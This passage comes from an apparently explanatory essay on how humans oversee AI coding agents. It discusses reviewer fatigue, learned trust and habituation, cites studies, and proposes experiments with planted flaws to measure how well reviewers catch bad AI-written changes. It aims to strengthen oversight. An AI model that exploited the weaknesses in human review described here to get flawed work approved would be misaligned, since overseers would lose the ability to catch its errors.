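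Better displays may not be enough either. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) designed a screen that spelled out a task's requirements and the assumptions an AI agent had made. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but they were not meaningfully more accurate. The added confidence could make their decisions worse if it leads them to check less.

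Of these remedies, asking for written reasons therefore has the strongest evidence, though it comes from only one class and eight suggestions. By the two-hundredth suggestion, a reviewer might paste in "looks fine" without thinking, and writing 200 reasons would itself be tiring. Asking for reasons only where a mistake would be serious seems sensible, as does inserting a few known errors to check whether reviewers still catch them.

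### An experiment to separate the causes

Most trials of computer advice aren't designed to detect changes over time. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials and found that only 51 dealt with the possibility that people respond differently as they get used to the advice. They propose splitting its total effect on a given decision into two parts. With $Y$ as the average outcome of that decision,

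$$Y_{\text{always}} - Y_{\text{never}} = (Y_{\text{first time}} - Y_{\text{never}}) + (Y_{\text{always}} - Y_{\text{first time}})$$

Here "always" means people have had advice on every decision so far, and "first time" means this is the first decision they have had advice on. Wang and Baiocchi call the first bracket the immediate effect and the second the habituation effect. To measure both, they would start giving people advice at different, randomly chosen times, and withdraw it at different times to see how people manage without it.

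Their habituation effect is broader than habituation in the psychological sense, because it includes learned trust. But it mostly excludes decision fatigue, because someone who first gets advice on the hundredth decision has already made 99 others, just like someone who has had advice all along. If deciding is equally tiring with and without advice, fatigue cancels out when the two are compared.

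Separating all the explanations would take a more elaborate experiment. For example, 300 programmers could spend two hours on AI-written code changes. Half of them would judge each change themselves, while the other half would only read the same changes alongside someone else's verdicts. Everyone would learn whether each change was sound, so both groups would see the same track record for the same length of time, but only the first would make decisions. All the programmers would then take a final test, in which they judge 60 new changes in random order. The researchers would plant flaws in half of these changes.

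The researchers also vary three other things at random. Either 5% or 40% of the agent's early changes are flawed. Programmers either take a 20-minute break before the final test or go straight on to it, and they have either an hour or half an hour to complete it. Within the test, half of the changes appear in the familiar layout and half in a new one.

| Explanation | Comparison | Result that would support it |
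|---|---|---|
| Decision fatigue | Judging or only reading beforehand | Judges have a lower d′, and a break narrows the gap |
| Learned trust | 5% or 40% of early changes flawed | Programmers are more lenient after 5%, with or without a break |
| Habituation | Familiar or new layout | Programmers miss more flaws in the familiar layout |
| Workload | Half an hour or an hour for the test | Less time lowers d′, whatever came before |

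Learned trust could also lower d′ if programmers who trust the agent stop opening the files, so the computer should record which files they open. Because the researchers set the agent's track record at random, they could still distinguish the effect of trust from that of fatigue.

If the programmers' d′ scores had a standard deviation of 0.5, excluding chance errors in the test, 300 people would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 in any one of the comparisons between groups. Every programmer counts towards all of these comparisons, which reduces the number of people needed. Testing whether a break helps judges more than readers would take about 1,200 people to detect a difference of the same size.

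A large company could run a longer version of the experiment, since one afternoon can't reproduce seven months of code review. It would randomly assign reviewers to start receiving the agents' changes in January, April or July, then give all of them the same changes in August, some with planted flaws. Because everyone would judge the same code, improvements in the agents could not explain a difference between the January and July groups. If the January group approved more sound changes and caught just as many flaws, its extra trust would be justified. If it missed more flaws without approving more sound changes, the company would have a reason to try rotation.
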